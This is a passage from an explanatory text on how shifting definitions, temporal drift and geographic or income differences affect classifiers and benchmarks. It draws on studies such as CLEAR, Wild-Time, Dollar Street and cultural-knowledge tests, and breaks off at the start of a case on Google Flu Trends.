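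A patient with a chest infection, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 100, but healthy organs, had sepsis under the old definition and doesn't under the new one. A patient whose kidneys are failing because of an infection, but who has only one of the old definition's four signs, has sepsis only under the new definition. Judged by the new definition, a classifier that follows the old one will therefore miss some cases and raise false alarms. The total number of cases could stay the same while the patients counted changed. Anyone who evaluates a sepsis-warning program, such as Epic's, needs to know which definition its developers used.

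### When people respond to their label

Unlike Pluto, people often react to how they are classified. Experts describe a kind of person, and the people they classify learn about the description or are treated differently because of it. Some then behave differently, until the description no longer fits and the experts revise it. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping kinds" for categories that change in this way.

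Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. American psychiatrists diagnosed it much more often in the 1970s and 1980s, while books and television made it familiar to the public. Hacking argued that patients learned from therapists and these accounts how someone with the condition behaves, and that some came to behave that way. Later patients typically reported more personalities than earlier ones. Psychiatrists also changed their description of the condition, and in 1994 renamed it dissociative identity disorder.

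This historical argument does not measure how large the effect was. Doctors may also have become better at recognising the condition, or readier to diagnose it in doubtful cases. Some philosophers object that looping is not unique to people, since bacteria also change when doctors identify and treat them. Hacking answered that people, unlike bacteria, can change because they know how others classify them.

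A loop, in which a label changes the people it is applied to, can also affect a category with an exact threshold. Someone who learns that a blood pressure of 134/84 now counts as hypertension may eat less salt and have a reading of 126/78, below the threshold, a year later. In such cases, classification is one of the causes of distribution shift, so an accurate classifier can help to make its own training data out of date.

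### What more data could settle

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two situations that can look the same in a table of votes. In one, each item has a single correct label, and annotators report it with some error. In the other, each annotator has their own view of the correct label and may also report that view with some error. In the first situation, extra votes can average out careless clicks, but correcting a mistake that most annotators share takes an expert or a better photograph. In the second, extra votes only measure how common each view is.

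Even estimating how people split over a label takes many judgments. With 51 per image, as in CIFAR-10H, the margin of error for an evenly split image is about ±14 percentage points, and halving it would take about 204. A larger survey could show that 55% of some population would call a container a cup, but not whether a benchmark should also accept "bowl" or whose usage the benchmark should follow.

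Medical definitions need both data and a decision. Studies can estimate how the risk of stroke rises with blood pressure, and how much treatment helps at 134/84. But if the risk rises gradually, someone still has to choose a threshold by weighing the benefit of earlier treatment against its costs and side effects. Once they choose a new one, training a model on more readings labelled under the old guideline only makes it learn the old definition more precisely. Looping kinds need fresh data as well, because people may have changed since the last sample, partly in response to what experts concluded from it.

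## How do data and categories change over time?

A category can keep its definition for decades while the data people collect about it changes. Its members may come to look different, some kinds of member may become more common than others, and new topics may appear. These changes affect a classifier in different ways. Suppose that a category y contains several kinds of member, as "computer" contains laptops, desktops and tablets, and let k stand for the kind. Then

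p(x|y) = Σ p(k|y) × p(x|y, k), summed over all kinds k

When manufacturers redesign laptops, p(x|y, k) changes for laptops. When people buy tablets instead of desktops, p(k|y) changes, even if every device looks the same. A new topic is a kind, or a whole category, that had zero probability in the training data.

For example, suppose that all computers are either laptops or tablets, and that a classifier recognises 95% of laptops and 60% of tablets. If tablets go from 5% to 40% of the photographs of computers, its accuracy on computers falls from about 93% to 81%, although no device has changed. The correction for label shift would not help, because p(x|y) has changed. A developer who had recorded which computers were tablets could have predicted the fall by reweighting the old photographs, but this is impossible for a new topic, which has no old photographs. New topics are still hard for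 recent systems. The 37 vision-language models in *What Remains OOD?* (2026) recognised "time-lagged" concepts less than half of the time on average.

### Computers and cameras from 2004 to 2014

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) collected examples of these changes for *The CLEAR Benchmark*. They divided about 7.8 million Flickr photographs by upload date into 11 periods with equal numbers of images. The first period ends in April 2007 and the last runs from September 2013 to April 2014. For each period after the first, they used CLIP, a vision-language model, to find photographs in ten categories they expected to change, such as computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay (dressing up as fictional characters). Three workers then checked each photograph. The benchmark has 300 images per category in each period, plus 300 that show none of the ten.

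The computers mostly show a change in appearance, from Apple's PowerBook G4 of 2004 to the MacBook Pro of 2011. The cameras changed in appearance too, and the category widened because people began to use "camera" for the one in a smartphone. Cosplay gained new topics because people tend to dress as characters who are popular at the time. The later photographs, for example, include characters from *Steins;Gate*, a series from 2011.

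Lin and colleagues trained models on a random 70% of the images from one period, then tested them on the other 30% and on images from the next period, which usually began less than a year later. Across nine training methods with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, accuracy was 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points lower on the next period. The drop was only 0.5 to 1.2 points when the same nine methods were used to train a simple classifier on features from a network already trained on 700,000 unlabelled photographs. Each comparison used the same trained model for both tests, so the drop must come from the test images.

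These small losses add up. A model trained on images from 2007–08 was about 90% accurate on other images from that period but 82% accurate on images from 2013–14, so its error rate nearly doubled in about six years. Testing the model on a random split would have given only the 90% figure.

Testing on the next period also leaves more images for training, because researchers don't have to hold back 30% of the current period. Training on all the images raised one ResNet-18 method's score on the next period from 74.3% to 77.1%. With the random split, the same method had scored 76.6% on held-out images from its own period, so the split had both overstated its performance on the next period and produced a worse model.

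These rates can't be generalized to all categories, because Lin and colleagues picked categories that change. But their way of finding images probably hid some of the change. CLIP ranked about 700,000 photographs per period, and workers saw only the few hundred that scored highest in each category. Because CLIP dates from 2021, it may have ranked older devices low if they looked unusual by then. Lin and colleagues also searched for "laptop" to find computers, so the benchmark can hardly show people moving from desktops to laptops or tablets.

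Examples within one dataset can also go out of date at different speeds. Jain and Shenoy (2024) note in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* that some topics on social media are always popular while others are soon forgotten.

### Which models lose most?

In 2022 researchers released Wild-Time, a collection of five datasets with time-stamped examples: American high-school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of scientific papers. The standard test trains a model on data from before a chosen date (1970 for the portraits) and tests it on data from after that date. Models performed an average of 20% worse on the later data than on test data from the training period, and none of the existing methods for handling shifts closed the gap.

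The scientific papers also show how changes to the categories themselves can be hard to separate from other changes. Wild-Time's task is to predict which of 172 subject categories a paper belongs to, and the archive that assigns these categories has since reclassified some fields. When Thomas and colleagues matched the papers to the archive's current records, they had to restore three old labels, including the one for systems and control.

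One split date gives one estimate of the loss, and a different date might give another. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, therefore used every possible date. They divided each dataset into periods and trained a separate model on all the data up to the end of each one. They then tested every model on every period and put the scores in a matrix:

M(i, j) = score of the model trained on data up to period i, tested on period j

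The diagonal cells, where i equals j, hold the scores an ordinary held-out test would give for the latest period. Cells where j is greater than i hold scores on data from after the training cutoff. Holzinger and Colletti define a model's decay as the average diagonal score minus the average score in these later cells.

The test used 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, with a model for almost every year. The task was to tell whether a portrait showed a male or a female student. Some networks learned only from the portraits. Others were frozen encoders, already trained on a large image collection and kept fixed while a small final layer learned the task. The table shows six of the 21 models, and its last column compares each loss with how far the model had scored above 50%, the score for guessing.

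| Model | Type | Same period | Later years | Points lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L | Convolutional | 93% | 79% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ResNet-L | Convolutional, with shortcuts between layers | 90% | 76% | 13.9 | 35% |
| MLP-L | No built-in knowledge of image layout | 85% | 73% | 12.2 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Frozen encoder | 80% | 71% | 9.2 | 31% |
| MLP-S | As MLP-L, but smaller | 69% | 62% | 7.1 | 37% |
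| DINOv3-S | Frozen encoder | 66% | 58% | 7.9 | 50% |

The convolutional networks lost the most points. Holzinger and Colletti think this is because they pick up small, local details that separate the sexes well in one period but become less informative as hairstyles, clothes and image quality change. Maps of which pixels mattered most fit this explanation, though they do not show which details stopped being useful. CNN-L relied mainly on the eyes, while MLP-L used the whole picture, including the background.

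However, a model that starts near 50% accuracy has few points to lose. CNN-L lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, while DINOv3-S lost half. CNN-L also had the highest accuracy of all 21 models in later years, so it is still the best choice for these portraits, even though its held-out score overstates its later accuracy by more than DINOv3-S's does. The models also differ in size, which complicates comparisons between designs. The smallest MLP, CNN and ResNet each lost less accuracy than at least one larger version.

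The decay also varied widely between cutoffs, which the average does not show. The convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost 16.7 points on later years, and the frozen encoders lost 21.4. With a cutoff of 1978, every family of models did better on later years than on 1978 itself, by 1.4 to 5.9 points. Portraits from 1978 may have been harder to classify, perhaps because many young men had long hair. If so, an old model's score can rise over time even as the data moves further from what it was trained on.

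For text, Holzinger and Colletti used 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. The models predicted each review's star rating from its words, and their score was the average squared error, with all five ratings weighted equally. Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, lost the most accuracy on later reviews. The error of one such network, BiLSTM-M, rose from about 0.70 to 0.82. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder, was the steadiest, with its error rising from about 0.81 to 0.85, but on average it was less accurate than BiLSTM-M on the later reviews. DeBERTa-v3 was slightly more accurate when both models had trained only on reviews up to mid-2014 or mid-2017, but less accurate when the cutoff was mid-2020 or mid-2023.

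Losses were smaller when the task was to sort scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven broad subjects. Models were scored on how often they ranked a random paper from a subject above a random paper from outside it. Those built on the encoder RoBERTa scored 97% to 98% on papers from the same period as their training data and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on later papers, whatever their design. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on reviews, lost 6.5 points.

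One reason for the small losses is that RoBERTa, released in 2019, had already learned the vocabulary of later papers, so a model built on it and "trained up to 2008" had some indirect knowledge of the following decade. The broad subject categories probably helped too. In Wild-Time's version, which had 172 categories and used only titles, performance fell by roughly 20%, although the two studies used different scores.

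### Web text since 2013

*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a news language model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news, the stale model's perplexity was up to 30% higher. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens (words or parts of words) the model is choosing between. It equals e raised to the model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A 30% increase in perplexity therefore adds log 1.3, or about 0.26, to the loss.

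Thomas and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale. They first measured how three collections of training text had changed since 2013: FineWeb-Edu (to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (to 2024). All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but their makers filtered the pages differently.

The trends were similar in all three collections. Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of subjects, the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and the average embedding (a list of numbers that represents what a text is about) all moved steadily further from those of 2013. By the end of the period, a single collection differed from its 2013 version about as much as DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC had differed from each other that year. Changes in the filters do not seem to explain this, because the quality scores used for filtering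 were nearly constant over most of the period.

Some of the drift came from changes in how Common Crawl collected pages rather than changes in the web itself. The mixture of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl began to add pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of different hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. This changed the text available for training models, but it is not evidence that people had begun to write about different things.

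Language models have also changed the web. A detection program's estimates of AI-written text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC were flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose steeply. Phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. AI-written text may have sped up the drift, but most of the trends began years earlier.

To find out whether any of this affects a model's predictions, Thomas and colleagues trained language models with 411 million parameters (adjustable numbers), each on about 8 billion tokens from a single year. Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s. Comparing L(2015, 2015) with L(2015, 2020) would not be enough, since 2020's text might be easier or harder for any model, as the portraits of 1978 apparently were. They therefore calculated the excess loss,

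ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

which compares two models on the same text. If the 2015 model had a loss of 3.2 on text from 2020 and the 2020 model had a loss of 3.1, the excess loss would be 0.1, and the older model's perplexity would be about 11% higher.

In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. For a given pair of years, the older model did worse on the newer text than the newer model did on the older text. One likely reason is that pages stay online, so an archive from 2020 contains much writing from 2013, while an archive from 2013 can't contain writing from 2020. The wider crawl after 2017 may also have contributed. Developers always face the harder direction, because they train on the past and deploy in the future. Vision-language models have the same problem, and *TiC-CLIP* (2023) introduced time-stamped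 images and captions for studying how to retrain them.

### How soon does a test score go out of date?

Benchmarks often combine questions from many years into one score. If accuracy varies with the date of the questions, that score may be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. Suppose a model's accuracy is one point lower on each successive year's questions. The average over the past five years will overestimate accuracy on next year's questions by three points, while the latest year's score will overestimate it by one. But the latest score is based on fewer questions, so it contains more random error. Which score predicts better depends on how quickly accuracy changes and how many questions each year has.

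Thomas and colleagues tested this with 19 open models, counting Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. They used 12 dated datasets from medicine, finance, law, patents, computer security and other fields. For each model and dataset, they predicted the score on the next year's or month's questions from the scores on earlier ones. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points:

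| Method of prediction | Error for next year | Error for next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight line through earlier scores | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average with more weight on recent scores | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a neural network for forecasting | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest score to predict next year's cut the error by about a third, or about one percentage point, compared with using the all-years average. For monthly scores, which are based on fewer questions, methods that smoothed out the noise did better than the latest score alone. Scores became less useful gradually as they aged, with no particular cutoff.

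The improvement was greater on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems. There, using the latest month's score cut the error from 15.5 points to 8.5. Some models could have seen the older problems in training, which would have inflated their earlier scores. But when Thomas and colleagues included only problems from after each model's training cutoff, using the latest score still cut the error by 39%.

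An out-of-date average can also lead developers to pick the wrong model. On Wild-Time's scientific papers, choosing the model with the best all-years average would have meant choosing Llama-3.1-70B in each of 11 years, but Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning was the best of the 19 models in ten of them. Across all the datasets, methods that took account of dates roughly halved the share of yearly choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. With monthly scores, though, using the latest score led to slightly worse choices than using the average. The latest score gave better predictions, but much of the improvement came from removing errors that all the models shared, which does not affect which model ranks first.

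The experiment imitates forecasting, but it gives little evidence of how models age after training. Many of the questions were older than the models that answered them, so a model's "next year" score often covered events it could have read about. Each model stayed the same while the questions changed from year to year.

### When newer data is easier

Accuracy often doesn't fall as data gets newer. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions from StreamingQA about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on questions about more recent articles. But on SCIDOCA, where a model has to work out which paper a missing citation refers to, both did worse on papers from later years.

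The model's knowledge of the world is unlikely to explain both trends. All the StreamingQA articles were years old when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and the web probably has more text about the news of 2019 than about that of 2008. In SCIDOCA, the possible answers are the other papers that the same paper cites. If later papers have longer reference lists, the model has more wrong answers to choose from, and the drop could reflect a harder task rather than unfamiliar science. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 also did better on later Reddit posts when they judged whether the posts, each with a picture and a title, were true or fake. The posts dated from 2012 to 2019, before the models' training cutoff.

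Whether models do worse on material published after their training cutoffs can depend on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) drew on mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025, a period that included the training cutoffs of all eight language models they tested. They used one of those models, OpenAI's o4-mini, to turn results from the papers into 1,643 multi-step reasoning problems. The models did slightly better on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

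The team also removed words from the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill the gaps. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. In a similar test with three older models and a different set of papers, it fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Having read an abstract helps with restoring its exact words, but much less with a long derivation. A theorem from 2025 also follows from the same mathematics as one from 2023, so a model doesn't need recent knowledge to derive it.

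A slightly easier set of late problems could explain the gain of 2.2 points, so the gain does not show that the models improved with distance from their training data. The models all answered the same problems and had cutoffs within 15 months of one another, so easier late problems would have raised all their scores together. Zhang and colleagues did not compare each model with one trained on more recent papers, which is how the excess loss is calculated for web text. Without that comparison, a change in a model's score could come from the model's age or from the difficulty of the new questions.

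## How do categories differ across countries, incomes and cultures?

Categories differ between places as well as between years. Two families may both own soap, a stove and a bed, but one family's versions may look nothing like the other's, and training data usually contains far more pictures of one family's things than of the other's. Researchers often study this with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects that records each household's country and monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

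*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six image-recognition systems on photographs from the Dollar Street dataset. Five were commercial services, from companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and the sixth was a network trained on public data. The researchers dropped vague classes such as "most loved item", leaving 117 object classes photographed in 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system gave five guesses per photograph, and annotators judged whether any matched the label.

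Accuracy was about 10% lower for photographs from homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those from homes with monthly incomes above $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. On average, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

All six systems labelled soap from a Nepalese home with a monthly income of $288 as "food", and their other guesses included cheese, bread and spam. For soap from a British home with a monthly income of $1,890, the guesses included "sink", "bathroom accessory" and "soap dispenser". Four of the six labelled spices in a Philippine home as bottles or drinks, while two recognised a spice rack in another home. DeVries and colleagues concluded that some objects look different in poorer homes and others, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom, appear in unfamiliar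 surroundings. All their annotators lived in the United States, which may have affected the judgments, though the researchers thought the effect was very small.

### Has progress on ImageNet helped everywhere?

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a newer collection of 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six regions. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line to the models' scores to estimate how much accuracy rose with each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

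| Test | Points gained per extra point on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 1.37 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (art and other depictions) | 1.50 |

Progress on ImageNet carried over to household photographs from around the world, but at less than half the rate that it carried over to the other tests.

Stronger models did not close the accuracy gap between regions. The ResNets in the study were on average 14.5 points less accurate on Dollar Street's African photographs than on its European ones, and the best CLIP model was 17.0 points less accurate. On GeoDE, the gap was 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. The Dollar Street gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. On GeoDE, a model's ImageNet score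 did not predict its gap.

The tripling partly reflects how poor the weakest models were. A model that recognises only 10% of the objects in European homes can't have a gap of more than 10 points. *STAMP* (2026), which introduces a way to predict how well models will do on shifted data, reports that the models it favours improved by roughly the same proportion in each of Dollar Street's income groups, and so gained more points on richer homes. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% in rich homes and from 30% to 45% in poor ones, both have risen by half, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 15. Errors have also fallen by a third in rich homes, but by only about a fifth in poor ones.

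Later models still have accuracy gaps between income groups and regions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy was 23% lower for low-income homes than for the richest group. Its relative gap between Europe and Africa was over 14%, down from over 17% for its predecessor, DINOv2.

Richards and colleagues had more success with representative data. They retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on Dollar Street photographs. Its accuracy on other Dollar Street photographs rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Such a large gain from retraining one layer suggests that the network already captured much of the necessary detail, and that part of the problem was how its ImageNet classes corresponded to Dollar Street's labels. Accuracy also rose on GeoDE, which has different classes, from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the regional gap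 there fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, so learning Dollar Street's labelling habits can't be the whole explanation.

### Which visual differences go with errors?

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what makes photographs from poorer homes harder to recognise. For each class they picked three typical photographs, usually those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators compared about 14,000 other photographs with these and marked how each differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour and background.

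Most factors were about equally common at all incomes. Texture was the main exception. Annotators marked it for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes but only 2.0% from high-income homes. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = [P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

CLIP's accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were the factors most closely associated with the gap. Each factor's ratio measures how much more common it is among a model's errors than among all the photographs, so a ratio of 1 means that it is twice as common. Across all incomes, CLIP's ratios were 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for partly hidden objects and 0.73 for objects that looked too small. In low-income homes, the ratio for texture was 1.7. Image resolution explained almost none of the errors, and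 the number of training images per class explained little.

These are associations, and texture can account for only part of the gap. If 10.2% of low-income photographs have an unusual texture and the error ratio is 1.7, unusual texture appears in at most about 28% of the errors on them. The typical photographs were also mostly ones that a network had found easy, so networks would be expected to have trouble with photographs that differed from them.

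Training models to rely less on texture has had mixed results. Gustafson and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way. It correctly classified 29.3% of photographs from low-income households with unusual textures, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But when Richards and colleagues tested the same technique, the accuracy gap between regions on Dollar Street grew from 15.2 to 16.2 percentage points.

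### Where the training photographs come from

Models may do worse on objects from some countries because few of those objects appear in their training data. DeVries and colleagues mapped the Flickr photographs in ImageNet and two other image collections, and found very few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. They also noted that collections like ImageNet start from a list of English words. Searching Flickr for the same word in English and Hindi returned visibly different pictures, and an Indian wedding looks very different from an American one.

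Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied three much larger collections of images with English captions: Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They took up to a million captions from each for 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens. A language model found the place names in each caption, looked them up in a geographical database and chose a country. A separate classifier removed images that didn't show the subject.

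The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images that the researchers could locate, while African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its total GDP (ρ = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In Re-LAION, the correlation was much weaker with population (0.26) and with GDP per person (0.22). Shares also varied with the language of the captions, and South America's was 26.4% among images with Spanish captions.

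More than half of the captions named no place, and the share was over 80% for kitchens and living rooms. The figures are therefore least certain for the household scenes where classifiers make the most errors. People may also be more likely to name the place when captioning a holiday picture than a picture of their own kitchen.

A country with more images doesn't always have more varied ones. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.54) in the Re-LAION dataset between how many images a country had and how much they varied. Norway had more images than Mexico, but they were less varied because so many showed mountains, bridges and scenic views. Adding more scenic images would do little to help a model recognise Norwegian kitchens.

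Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared models trained with equal computation on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. When the models had to identify where Dollar Street photographs came from, after seeing ten examples per place, their error rate fell from 64.6% with a billion pairs to 53.7% with 100 billion. When they had to name the objects in the photographs, it fell only from 50.0% to 47.4%. The larger collection evidently taught the models much more about how places look than about what to call the things in them. Wang and colleagues also estimated that the error rate for naming objects would level off at about 44% with unlimited computation, whichever of the three collections they used. That figure is an extrapolation, but it raises the question of whether some of these errors come from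 the labels.

### Is a clay cooler a refrigerator?

Under-sampling and mismatched categories can both lower accuracy, but they need different remedies. If a training set for "soap" includes bottles but too few bars, the mix of kinds within the category, p(k|y), differs between training and deployment, and more photographs of bars should help. If one data collector labels a clay pot that keeps food cool as "refrigerator" and another labels it "pot", they disagree about p(y|x), the right label for the same input, and more photographs of clay pots won't resolve the disagreement.

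Dollar Street has many labels of this kind. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Culture Affordance Atlas* that it groups clay pots, cooler boxes and electric refrigerators under "refrigerator". Its "toothpaste" photographs include charcoal that a family in Malawi used to clean their teeth, and its "beds" include straw mats. On average, 38.25% of the images under a topic showed an object that did not match the topic's label. This figure is rough because AI models named the objects and judged whether they matched, although the researchers corrected 1,458 of the names by hand.

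Labels like these can create a gap between rich and poor homes even if a model recognises objects equally well in both. Suppose that a model correctly names 80% of objects everywhere, but the label gives an object's function instead of its usual name in 5% of photographs from rich homes and 25% of those from poor homes. If the model gets no credit for those photographs, it scores 76% for rich homes and 60% for poor ones. Nobody has measured how much of the real gap these labels cause. They can't easily explain why all six systems mistook some soap for food.

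Nwatu and colleagues tried labelling objects by what people use them for, replacing "bed", for example, with "object that provides a place to sleep". They had CLIP rank all the photographs by how well they matched each label. For a topic with N photographs, they measured recall, the share of those photographs that ranked in the top N. Labelling by function narrowed the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP2, a newer model.

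Function labels lowered overall recall, so the narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better results for poor homes. If recall fell from 70% to 55% for rich homes and from 50% to 41% for poor ones, for example, the gap would narrow by 6 points even though both groups were worse off. CLIP also returned the wrong objects for some function labels, such as dishes and cutlery for an "object that cleans dishes and utensils". Combining an object's name with its function, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", raised recall markedly for poorer homes and lowered it slightly for richer ones.

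Gustafson and colleagues asked annotators from several countries about 2,476 Dollar Street photographs whose labels an earlier annotator had rejected. Annotators from the photograph's own region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and those from other regions 46.8% of the time. For disputed "refrigerators", such as clay coolers, the overall rejection rate was 83.5%. So the unusual labels don't seem to reflect local meanings that outsiders had missed. But this compares regions, and online annotators may live quite differently from the poorest families in their own region.

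Whether the clay pot should count as a refrigerator depends on how the label will be used. An app that suggests where to keep milk could reasonably count it, but a survey of electricity use should not. A benchmark that labels the pot only as "refrigerator" suits the app, while one that records both the object and its function could serve either use.

Translation can cause similar problems with abstract categories. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 210 concepts by how well they correspond between Chinese and Spanish. Some match fully, some overlap only in part, and some have no equivalent. The Chinese *guójiā* overlaps in part, because it can correspond to either *nación* (nation) or *Estado* (state) in Spanish. *Yuan*, roughly a fated connection between people, has no equivalent, since *destino* (destiny) means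 something different. A developer who translates a list of labels word for word has to pick one Spanish word for *guójiā*, so some examples will have the wrong label however carefully the annotators work.

### Food, customs and everyday knowledge

Newer multimodal models can answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, so researchers now test them on cultural knowledge as well as on object names. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, wrote multiple-choice questions about food, sport, holidays and other parts of daily life in 16 regions. They asked about each fact in three ways. One question named a region and asked which thing was typical of it, another named the thing and asked for the region, and a third replaced the thing's name with an AI-generated picture. These are average accuracies of 12 models, in per cent, for six of the regions:

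| Region | Region given, choose the thing | Thing named, choose the region | Thing pictured, choose the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| Mexico | 59.1 | 55.0 | 77.1 |
| Iran | 52.1 | 46.3 | 70.3 |
| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 |

The difference between the United States and North Korea was about 15 points when the question gave the region, but 42 points when the models had to choose it. This may be because models that can't identify the region tend to pick a familiar country, which would raise their scores on American questions and lower them on North Korean ones. The size of a cultural gap can therefore depend heavily on how researchers word the question.

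The models also often gave inconsistent answers. GPT-4o, the best of the 12, chose the right region for 92.0% of the pictures and 63.4% of the names, but got both right for only 60.8% of the facts. The pictures may have been easier because the image generator's instructions included the region, so a picture could contain other clues to the region.

Backgrounds can also mislead models about food. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could name a dish and the country most closely associated with it. The images showed 247 foods from 30 countries on a plain background, beside another dish, or in front of a street or landmark. Adding a second dish or a background lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points for the dish's name and by up to 14 points for its country. Across the models, about 15% of answers changed to the country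 of the added dish or background, and another 12% to a different country on the same continent.

The models were most accurate when the background came from the dish's own country. Their reliance on the background resembles that of a classifier that mistakes a camel on grass for a cow. Most photographs of Japanese food probably come from Japan, so the background is useful evidence, but it can mislead a model when someone photographs ramen near the Eiffel Tower. Most of the images were synthetic, but the models showed the same pattern on 100 real photographs of meals, where they did best when both dishes came from the same country and worst when they came from different ones.

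Kim and colleagues then trained two open models on mixed scenes. On images of single dishes with backgrounds, accuracy at naming the country rose from 5.7% to 8.6% for one model and from 2.1% to 4.2% for the other. Telling the models to ignore the background helped less with these images.

Social norms are harder still, because a small detail can change what a scene means. In *NORMVIZ* (2026), Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a guest in Japan who gives a plate decorated with four koi. The gift is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", but a plate with three koi would be neutral. Their benchmark has 3,272 pairs of images like this from 16 countries. For each image, a model must classify the behaviour as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral in that country, and it gets credit only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly.

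Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of the pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the scores to 40.8% and 45.3%. Both models still misjudged more than half of the pairs, so errors in recognizing the images were only part of the problem.

The test treats each country as having one set of norms. Three people from the relevant country judged each pair, and Yerukola and colleagues kept it only if a majority agreed on the labels. This makes the answers more reliable but leaves out customs that people within a country disagree about, much as ImageNet's builders dropped images that voters disagreed about.

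Training on 64,000 synthetic images with explanations raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL 4B, from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's score. The largest gains were for countries in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but the model's score on the pairs from Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

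## What has happened when deployed systems met a changed world?

Organisations that deploy a model face changes that nobody chose, unlike researchers who test one on photographs they have selected from other years or countries. These organisations may learn of a problem only from users' complaints or an outside study. Many of the best-documented cases come from medicine and public health, where someone usually records the right answer eventually.

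### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure about a week late, so a good estimate from searches would have given earlier warning. Flu Trends was a linear model rather than a deep network. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's engineers built it with 45 variables picked from 50 million search queries. They fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

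Testing on a later season is stricter than testing on a random split, but one ordinary winter could not show how the model would handle an unusual year. Correlation is also a weak measure of accuracy, because estimates that are all 10 percentage points too low can still correlate perfectly with the true values.

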